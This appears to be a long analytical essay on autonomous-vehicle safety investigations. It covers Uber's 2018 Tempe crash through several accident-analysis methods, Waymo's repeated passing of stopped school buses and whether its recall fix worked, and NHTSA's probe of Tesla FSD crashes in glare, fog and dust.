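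The same seconds also show a design failure. All of Uber's Volvo test cars used the same software, so any of them would have discarded an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In ISO 21448's terms, discarding the history was the functional insufficiency, and Herzberg's crossing was the triggering condition.

The trigger may have been wider than "a jaywalker with a bicycle" in some ways and narrower in others. The software had no built-in jaywalking goal for pedestrians, but it could predict from a person's measured movement that they would cross the road, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Jaywalking alone might therefore not have made it fail. The dangerous combination was sideways movement and a changing classification, which could also have occurred with someone pushing a shopping cart or a stroller. Engineers could have tested this by replaying the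 crash in simulation with different objects.

Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He noted that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70% between intersections. A person crossing a dark road away from a crosswalk is therefore typical of the pedestrians whom cars kill, even though such crossings are unusual per mile driven.

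Uber, Volvo and Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, later tested what might have prevented the crash. Uber simulated the scene with software from September 2018, which recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations in her movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham got a similar result on a track, where a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

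Better software, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life. To predict whether the failure will recur, it is more useful to ask which of the three causes are still present in other cars than to argue about which was the real one.

Uber dealt with several of them before it resumed testing in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying the object and allowed for jaywalking. Uber also removed the pause, let the brakes build force four times as fast, kept Volvo's system on and put two employees in each car. Because Uber changed so much at once, its successful simulation does not show which software change made the difference.

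### The same crash through four methods

Stanton applied eight methods, including CAST, to the Tempe crash and published the results in March 2019. Four of the methods show how an investigator's findings depend on the method chosen.

| Method | How it works | What it found in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Joins events with AND and OR gates | Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, Volvo's braking was off and the operator reacted too late; long, solitary shifts may have contributed |
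| HFACS | Sorts failures into categories based on the Swiss cheese model | Uber gave the operator too many tasks and did not identify risky behavior in its testing program |
| AcciMap | Links decisions at every level, from equipment to international bodies | Companies were competing to release the first self-driving car, and Arizona encouraged Uber to test there after a permit dispute in California |
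| CAST | Looks for missing or inadequate control at each level | Volvo let Uber disable its safety system, and no regulation required a risk assessment |

The fault tree focused on events close to the crash, while AcciMap and CAST extended to regulators and standards bodies. But Stanton had to rely on press coverage and the NTSB's short preliminary report. None of his analyses mentions the discarded tracking history, and his CAST analysis records only an early misclassification of the pedestrian. He also described the street as unlit, but police found five of the six nearby streetlights working. Covering every level of a system does not help an investigator find a code fault that the developer has not yet disclosed.

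From the same limited evidence, Stanton concluded that the flaws in Tempe mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB's final report makes that doubtful because managers seldom watched the recordings, the software gave no alert when its one-second pause began, and the operators' experience of jaywalkers did not lead engineers to add jaywalking as a goal.

Stanton and two other specialists preferred AcciMap overall. They rated CAST as harder and slower to use, although it was the only other method to cover every level. They relied on expert judgment and did not measure whether one method leads to better repairs than another.

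### Looking for hazards before an accident

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, uses the same model of control before anything has gone wrong. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, describes it as a way of analyzing hazards that does not stop at component failures. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the control structure and then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the command to brake hard, they might look like this:

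| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The software does not brake for a person outside a crosswalk |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | It brakes hard for a plastic bag while a truck is close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It waits a second after recognizing an emergency |
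| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes before the person has left the lane |

Next, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to each one. For the first row, the software might reclassify the person and lose track of their movement. The table also shows a conflict, since Uber's pause reduced the danger in the second row but created the one in the third. An analyst who saw both rows before the crash could have asked for a solution that did not rely entirely on the operator.

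Wataru Suzuki's 2025 thesis, which is on MIT's list, applied STPA to a Japanese high-speed railway that plans to automate part of the driver's job. In one scenario, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train and the platform doors. A 2023 study by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas, also on the list, applied STPA to an aircraft controlled by a neural network.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) evaluated the method for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The models' developers had all published safety frameworks, but none detailed a structured way to identify hazards. Mylius found that STPA could identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside existing measures such as tests of what a model can do. He also thought language models could do part of the work, reducing the burden on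 human experts.

For a medical chatbot, an analyst might study the command to block a dangerous answer. A filter could identify every dangerous answer correctly but still give that command too late, after the user has read the first few lines. A developer who measured only the filter's accuracy would not notice the problem.

A longer list of possible causes is not necessarily better, since some may be harmless or very unlikely. To show that STPA improves safety, researchers would need to check whether the extra causes it identifies go on to contribute to real incidents, or whether removing them prevents incidents.

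### Where should an investigator stop?

Critics can object that a systemic analysis has no natural end. Uber removed the second employee to run more cars, and it wanted more cars because it was competing with other companies. Investors encouraged the competition, and an investigator could then ask why investors like self-driving cars. The five whys has the same weakness, since five is an arbitrary place to stop.

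One practical way to limit a causal analysis is to stop at the last controller that could have enforced the safety constraint. The analysis would then include Arizona, which could have required a safety plan before it allowed testing, but not investors' general enthusiasm for new technology, which nobody could change by issuing a command. This rule keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves out causes that nobody can fix, even though they may make the accident likely to recur.

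Hindsight is a more serious problem. After a crash, missed warnings look obvious, and an investigator may forget how many other warnings led to nothing. CAST addresses this by having investigators ask why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, but the investigators still know the outcome.

Separating what people knew before the crash from what investigators learned afterward helps avoid hindsight. Uber was already training operators to deal with jaywalkers, and its managers had caught 18 people breaking the phone rules, so it is fair to point to those facts. It is less clear whether anyone at Uber had realized what could happen when the software discarded an object's tracking history.

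Even when people knew about a flaw before an accident, that does not show how much the flaw contributed. Uber also lacked a safety division during many trips that ended safely. Engineers can rerun the crash in a simulation with different software, but they cannot test a different safety culture that way. To estimate the effect of an organizational flaw, researchers would have to compare many companies or many periods. The NTSB's conclusions about Uber's culture are plausible, but they rest on weaker evidence than its account of the software.

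### Would two analysts agree?

If two teams drew different control structures for the same accident, they might blame different controllers. Stanton's comparison rated the evidence for reliability and validity as high for fault trees and medium for AcciMap, but did not rate it for CAST. CAST does have a built-in scheme for classifying causes, which the two favored methods do not have. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues warn in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a journal version of the comparison, that its absence raises doubts about whether different analysts would get the same results.

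A defender of CAST could reply that two different diagrams may still lead to the same repairs. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same evidence and comparing their recommendations. Until they do, a second team's independent analysis is a sensible precaution when a company's license depends on the result.

### Can the method find an isolated failure?

CAST and STPA seem to find systemic causes everywhere, which is the objection that matters most for the edge-case dispute. The summaries of at least six studies on MIT's list, on subjects from offshore helicopters to Navy shipyards, report systemic factors or flaws. One of them, a 2023 study of how American laboratories exchange data, found "deep systemic flaws rather than isolated failures". This may be partly because analysts tend to choose subjects that already look troubled. But Leveson herself warned in 2004 that an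 accident model can filter what investigators notice, and the warning applies to STAMP as well.

Suppose one car's brake hose bursts because a worker nicked it with a knife, but every other hose in the fleet is sound. A CAST analyst would ask why the worker had a knife near the hose and why inspectors missed the cut. Both questions are reasonable, and the answers would probably lead to a recommendation for better inspections. The report would then describe a systemic flaw, even if no other hose ever burst.

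Leveson's defenders can fairly reply that the method is meant to prevent accidents, and that better inspections may be worthwhile even if this accident was a fluke. But if almost every analysis finds systemic flaws, finding some after a robotaxi crash does little to show whether the crash will recur, and the company could accept the whole analysis and still maintain that the crash was a one-off.

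More specific findings deserve more weight because they could turn out to be false. "Uber had an inadequate safety culture" is hard to disprove, but an engineer can check the code to see whether "the software discards an object's previous positions when it changes the classification." The engineer can then replay the crash on other copies of the software and with other objects in the road to see whether the failure recurs. If it appears only in the damaged car, the failure is isolated, even if the analyst found flaws in the company.

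## Did the repair work? Waymo and stopped school buses

A repair tests the diagnosis behind it, because a failure should stop once its only cause is removed. If the failure continues, the engineers may have been wrong about the cause or removed only part of it, or there may be another cause. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the company has disclosed the cause it found and the dates of its repair. Many of the incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where every school bus has cameras, so outsiders can see at least some of what happened after the repair.

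### The cause that Waymo found

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers traveling in either direction must stop for it, as the City of Austin's *Mobility Matters* explains.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the failures to a bad interaction between a new software release and an older feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. The release, dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

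Engineers could test this explanation by replaying the same encounters with the old and new predictions, each with the priority-vehicle feature on and off. If Waymo is right, the car should leave early only with the new predictions and the feature on.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). This fault could not have appeared in those miles, because the faulty combination did not exist until August. Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and past children who were getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation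 on October 17.

Austin's school district reviewed its footage only after the Atlanta case. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that by late October the district had found 12 violations and asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule.

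The fix made the software prioritize waiting for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm over clearing the way. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The company linked the fault to 12 citations dated from September 25 to November 14. These are not the same 12 the district had found by October. Waymo knew of no collisions.

### Violations after the update

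On November 20, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed stopped school buses 19 times since August. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) states that five of these violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about its software updates. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

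They had reason to be alarmed, but it was too early to judge the repair. The latest of the 19 violations happened on November 14, and the update did not reach the last cars until November 17. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours each school day, while children were traveling, but Waymo declined. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would pause operations and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

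Better evidence came on December 1, when a Waymo car passed another Austin bus two weeks after every car had received the update. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, took this as a sign that the changes had not solved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. Four days later, Waymo announced a recall, but it considered its recent fixes sufficient and still would not suspend service, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

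The December 10 recall filing described the November update and added no new software, so the district was referring to one repair when it complained of violations after "the November software update and December software recall". Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seemed to have "two failed fixes", which may count the same update twice.

In early December, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The violations continued afterward, but that is weak evidence about the exercise's value, because new data cannot change a car's behavior until engineers have used it in a new release. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo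 cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was now examining whether its cars recognized the signals, whereas the recall had concerned what they did while waiting.

FOX 7 Austin listed further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, which brought the district's total to 24. Another followed on January 14. On March 25, a Waymo car passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. That makes seven known violations in Austin after the update was complete.

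### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Investigators have published a detailed account of only one of the seven incidents, the one on January 12. That account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is a preliminary report, so details may change.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a wide, undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car.

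In a CAST analysis of this incident, the safety constraint would be that a car must not pass a school bus that is signaling traffic to stop. Several people, organizations and machines could help enforce it.

| Controller | What it can do | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Wait or drive on | Sensor readings and the answers from remote assistance |
| Remote assistance agent | Answer the software's question | The question and whatever the car sends with it |
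| Waymo's engineers and managers | Change the software, change the rules for remote advice, suspend service | Monitoring, citations and complaints |
| Bus driver | Signal to traffic with lights and stop arms | A view of the road |
| School district | Issue citations, ask Waymo to suspend service | Footage from the bus cameras |
| NHTSA | Demand information, order a recall | Waymo's reports, complaints and news coverage |

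The software did the right thing at first, and it asked for help when it was unsure. But its question combined two conditions, so the agent had to be right about both, and "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered as it did. Four vehicles had already driven past, which may have made the bus look inactive.

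Remote assistance is only advice, and the car controls its own motion. The stop arms were still out, so the software could have kept waiting. Evidently, Waymo had designed the system so that one mistaken "No" from a remote assistant could send the car past them.

Retraining the agent would leave the same arrangement in every other car. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Suppose there are 5,000 a week, the cars ask for help in one out of 20, and agents wrongly answer "No" to one question in 100. The cars would then pass two or three buses a week. A rule that keeps the car waiting until the stop arm retracts would prevent many of these errors even if the agents got no better, provided the car can see the arm. It would delay passengers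 briefly.

The control structure also has a gap higher up. The district had the clearest view of the violations but no power to stop the cars, and Waymo, which had that power, disagreed with the district about the risk.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus. NHTSA sent the request on December 3, and Waymo's answer was due on January 20, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street. A Senate investigation later raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication.

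### How many clean days are enough?

One way to judge a repair is to wait and see whether the failure comes back. Waymo tied 12 citations from the 51 days between September 25 and November 14 to the recalled fault, or 0.24 a day. By the rule of three, the wait needed is three divided by this rate, so about 13 days without a citation would rule out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence.

A partial repair is harder to detect. If the update removed 80% of the problem, citations would continue at 0.047 a day, and it would take 64 days without a citation to rule that out. Someone who stopped counting after two weeks could easily mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

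Both figures need correcting for the school calendar and the staged rollout. School buses carry few children on weekends and holidays, and only 37 of the 51 days were weekdays. From November 5, a growing number of cars had the new software, so the 12 citations came from less driving on the old software than the dates suggest. If Waymo updated the same number of cars each day, the period was equivalent to about 34 weekdays with every car on the old software.

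| How the days are counted | Rate before the repair | Clean days needed to rule out no improvement | Clean days needed to rule out an 80% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 12 in 51 | 13 | 64 |
| Weekdays | 12 in 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Weekdays, corrected for the rollout | 12 in 34 | 9 | 43 |

Counting calendar days instead of school days could have led an analyst to conclude too early that the violation rate had fallen. Austin has no known violations for the 13 days from November 18 to November 30, so a count of calendar days would have been enough to rule out the old rate on the evening before the next violation. But if schools closed for all of Thanksgiving week, the buses ran on only four of those days. Even with no improvement, there was about a one in four chance that four school days would pass without a citation.

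Twelve is also a small number to base a rate on. Its 95% interval runs from 6.2 to 21, and if the true average is at the lower end, an analyst would need nearly twice as many clean days.

### Seven violations that the recall did not explain

The district recorded 19 violations by November 14, and Waymo tied 12 citations to the recalled fault. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's violations have no stated cause. Completely repairing that fault might therefore have left more than a third of the violations unaddressed.

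About 62 school days passed from the start of classes to November 14. If the update did nothing, violations should have continued at 19 per 62 school days. If it completely removed the recalled fault and nothing else changed, they should have fallen to seven per 62.

| Period | School days (approximate) | Forecast if the update did nothing | Forecast if it removed only the recalled fault | Known violations in Austin |
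|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 to January 14 | 26 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| January 15 to March 25 | 43 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| March 26 to November 9 | 100 | 31 | 11 | None, if Waymo is right |

The last row relies on Waymo's statement in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. The forecasts also assume that the cars kept encountering school buses at the same rate and that the news reports included every violation.

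The record from the first two months looks more like a failed repair than a successful one, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the update had removed the recalled fault and left the others, there would still have been about an 8% chance of six or more violations.

After mid-January, violations fell well below both forecasts. The November update had already been in every car for two months, so it was probably not the only cause of the drop. Waymo may have released better software for recognizing signals, changed its rules for remote assistance, or routed its cars away from bus stops. The company credits "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses", which could cover all of these. If the record is complete, the most effective repair came after the one in the recall.

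### The old cause, or a new one?

Some of the seven violations after the update could still have come from the recalled fault. The repair changed what the software prioritizes when it detects a school bus with active signals, so it can help only if the software recognizes those signals. The recall report also doesn't mention any correction to the new prediction method. The software may therefore still have incorrectly concluded that the car was blocking someone, which could have led to violations wherever the new priority did not apply.

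Stronger evidence suggests that several causes existed from the start. Waymo's engineers found the recalled fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that cars were already passing some buses before the increase. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Austin's violations began in the first week of classes, when the release was at most a few days old and Waymo had not yet deployed it broadly.

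The videos from before the update also show more than one kind of mistake. NewsNation described cars that stopped briefly and then went around the bus, which fits the recalled fault. Others drove past the first stop arm and halted abruptly before the second. These cars had not been waiting for the bus, so they can't have left early to clear the way. Waymo gave another explanation for the Atlanta incident in September, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

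On January 12, the car waited and then left while the stop arms were still out, as the recall report describes the defect. But the car had asked remote assistance whether the signals were active, and it left after an agent said they were not. That exchange points to a different cause, though on a bus camera the incident would look like proof that the repair had failed. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the car was trying to clear the way for the bus.

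An outsider who counts violations would put this incident in the same failure class as those in September, while an engineer who reads the logs might not. Counting violations measures the risk, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move, but engineers can learn what to repair next only from the logs.

Most likely, the November update removed most or all of the recalled fault, and cars kept passing buses because of other weaknesses, including in how they recognized signals and used remote advice. The evidence for these other weaknesses is better than the evidence that the update fixed the fault, because only Waymo and its regulators have seen the logs of the other six violations. Even if the violations had stopped completely in November, that would not have proved Waymo's diagnosis, because the same release contained "other enhancements" to how its cars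 behave around school buses.

Some of these weaknesses may extend beyond school buses. Talk1370 reported that the NTSB was also reviewing cases in Austin where Waymo cars drove past lowered railroad crossing arms, which it called "edge-case" failures. Stop arms and crossing arms are both temporary signals to stop. If the software is bad at reading such signals, the incidents belong in one class, but nobody has published evidence that they share a cause.

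### Did the counting change?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

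Austin's known record shows the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before that date and seven after it. If NHTSA included all 19, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, and at least 13 of those do not appear in Austin's public record. They could have happened in other cities, or Waymo may have reported them from its own monitoring.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) examined the filing and found that NHTSA had kept the total confidential. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin's school district. NHTSA may have listed only citations issued after the repair, since eight is close to the seven known cases, but this is a guess.

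The repair may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. On Austin's calendar, there were about 62 school days before the update was complete and about 170 between then and the query. If each period had the same number of incidents, the daily rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Reporting probably improved too, because the investigation gave school districts and Waymo a reason to look harder for incidents.

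NHTSA's definition is also wider than the recalled defect. Its December request covered any car that passed a bus whose stop arm was extended or just starting to extend. The recall covered only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon. Some of the later incidents may therefore fall outside the defect that the repair addressed.

A change in how violations were counted cannot explain why they continued in Austin, though. The district reviewed its footage back to the start of the school year, so the same cameras cover the months before and after the update. The review process was also the same. Software flags a possible violation, staff at the camera company BusPatrol check the video, and the district's police decide whether to send a citation.

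Waymo's claim of no citations since March can be true even if NHTSA is right, because all the later incidents could have happened between November and March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reported the claim. The period since March covers the summer holidays but still includes about 100 school days. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length would put the violation rate in Austin at least 90% below its level in the fall of 2025, whichever change caused the drop.

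But a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman pointed out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing the violations happen. In a city without cameras, a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone outside Waymo knowing. A lack of citations is therefore good evidence about Austin but weak evidence about most other places.

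### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo's chief safety officer also told reporters he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and on January 12 five human drivers passed the same bus. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

Austin's figures don't show whether Waymo's cars did worse than other vehicles. By January, the district had issued more than 7,000 citations since the start of the school year, and 24 of them, or about one in 290, went to Waymo. Waymo's cars did as badly as everyone else if they made up one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and ten times worse if they made up one in 2,900. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but an analyst would also need the number for other traffic.

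The district's police instead noted that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received two dozen. The difference is partly due to counting Waymo's whole fleet as one driver. If Austin's buses shared the roads with 500,000 drivers, 7,000 citations would reach only about 1.4% of them, so few people would get two even if fines did not change how they drove. Waymo's cars all run the same software, and one company receives all their citations.

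Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. It then decided to recall the software, even though Waymo's vehicles compared well with human drivers.

### What the investigators can still find out

In December, NHTSA requested most of the evidence needed to identify the causes. For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, the time of any request for remote help, and video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do.

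With those records, investigators could sort each later incident by cause. If the software had concluded that it was blocking a priority vehicle, the recalled fault was still present. If the software had failed to recognize the signals, or the car had left after wrong advice, the cause was different. Investigators could then replay each incident with the software from before August, the August release and the November update. If the car passes the bus with all three versions, it has a weakness older than the recalled fault.

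NHTSA could also use the number of encounters to calculate a failure rate per stopped bus, which would not depend on school holidays or fleet size. The agency aims to complete a recall query in eight months, which in this case means early July 2027.

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and had not published a final report by November. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also asked how anyone outside a company can check its next claim that a fault is fixed, a question that the answer about Waymo's software won't resolve.

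## Can a crash be blamed on the choice of sensors or on end-to-end learning?

Waymo changed its cars' software to try to stop them from passing school buses. Some critics think that certain failures come from a system's architecture, meaning its sensors and the way engineers divide the driving task between parts of the software. They often blame Tesla's reliance on cameras alone to watch the road, and some developers' use of end-to-end learning, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving actions. If the critics are right, a patch won't be enough, and a company may have to put new hardware in millions of cars or rebuild its software.

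### What would count as evidence?

Blaming a crash on an architecture requires a shared mechanism, an account of how that choice produces the failure in every copy. One such mechanism is that cameras cannot see through thick dust. Showing that a crashed car had only cameras is not enough, because something else, such as bald tires, could have caused the crash. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, so its sensors are a poor explanation for her death.

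The critic also needs a comparison with systems built differently. If cars with radar hit just as many vehicles per mile driven in fog, the mechanism may be real but make little difference. (Some courts ask a related question, whether the manufacturer could have chosen a safer alternative design.)

The hardest thing to show is that no update within the same design would remove the failure, because engineers may find one later. One failed update is weak evidence of this, and a physical reason why no update could work is much stronger. However, critics sometimes assume such a reason without checking which failure it applies to.

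### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Investigators are also reviewing six more recent incidents. NHTSA had begun with four crash reports in October 2024.

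The agency is concerned about glare, fog and airborne dust, which it considers relatively common. Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, wrote that these conditions "are not exotic edge cases". That is right in the everyday sense of "edge case", but only Tesla can say how well its training data covered them.

NHTSA alleges a defect in the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view has become poor and warn the driver. The agency does not allege that the lack of radar is itself a defect. Tesla developed the system in mid-2021, as the company began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

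The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) outline how Tesla's software responds to poor visibility. Tesla trained at least two versions, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, on examples of good and bad visibility. The software appears to compare a confidence score with a cut-off, then keep driving, alert the driver or hand over control. A delay at any of these steps leaves the driver less time to react.

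In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the cameras and their software missed a vehicle, and the degradation detector failed to warn the driver in time that they might.

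Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. It later told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Even if it had prevented all three, six would remain. The 95% interval for three out of nine is about 7% to 70%, so the update might help in very few similar crashes or in most of them. The nine crashes also may not be typical, because NHTSA thinks limitations Tesla described in its data may have led to under-reporting.

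NHTSA is concerned that the detector fails "both as originally deployed and later updated". But in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the agency still has to test this suspicion.

### Which part could software fix?

Suppose dust limits the cameras' view to 50 meters and a car is traveling at 65 mph. Under hard braking of 7 meters per second squared, it needs about 60 meters to stop, plus whatever distance it covers before the brakes engage. If the delay is t seconds and the speed is v meters per second, the total distance is

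d = vt + v² / 14

The stopping distance d is about 75 meters with a half-second delay for the software, and about 104 meters with 1.5 seconds for a driver to notice the problem and react. In either case, the car will hit a stopped truck that first becomes visible at 50 meters.

A software update can make the car slow down in dust, although it can't make an ordinary camera see a truck that the dust completely hides. The car could stop within 50 meters from about 52 mph under software control, or from about 40 mph with an alert driver. Sensible human drivers also slow down in thick fog. A camera-only car therefore can't drive through the dust both fast and safely, but it can drive slowly enough to stop before hitting anything, provided the software can estimate how far the cameras see.

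A degradation detector is meant to make roughly that estimate. An inadequate detector would be a design failure even if using cameras alone were reasonable. Some of the remedies would also be cheap. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and it could reverse both changes without changing the sensors.

Glare may be easier to fix than dust. According to the summary NHTSA published when it closed its preliminary evaluation, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the name is accurate, the software uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could recover detail lost in processing but not light that dust scattered before it reached the lens. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether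 the feature would have improved detection in each crash. If it would have helped only in the glare crashes, those belong in a different failure class from the dust crashes.

### "Radar Saves Us"

In its July 2 request, NHTSA also asked about Tesla's decision to drop radar. During the earlier investigation, Tesla had submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considered the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for every related message, test record and safety assessment.

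The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found. They may have compiled cases in which radar prevented a crash, or they may have argued for radar and been overruled on better evidence. Electrek reported that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its engineers, who warned that environmental interference could make cameras fail. Such a warning would show that Tesla knew of the risk, but not how many crashes radar would have prevented.

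Several other questions would help to fill that gap.

| Evidence needed to blame the sensors | What NHTSA requested in July | What NHTSA had published in March |
|---|---|---|
| A shared mechanism | How far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | A concern that performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants |
| A comparison with another design | Tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and any comparisons between configurations | No comparison of cars with and without radar |
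| No update that removes the failure | Every relevant change, with the expected and actual reduction in crashes | Tesla's estimate that one update may have affected three crashes out of nine |

NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even with complete answers, investigators could not calculate a crash rate per foggy mile. They would have to rely on controlled tests or find another way to estimate the miles driven in those conditions.

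Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Electrek (2026) reported that an incomplete response could cost the company up to $27,874 a day. On August 6, however, NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026), including those about "Radar Saves Us", the tests around the 2021 change and the crashes.

The public may never see the most useful answers. Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In a separate case brought by The Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's software and hardware versions and crash narratives were confidential (Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)). NHTSA aims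 to complete the analysis within 18 months, by September 2027.

### Would radar have helped?

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argued that radar would detect obstacles the cameras miss. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. These waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching.

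Jalopnik quoted two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for removing radar. He said that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also said that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more noise than information.

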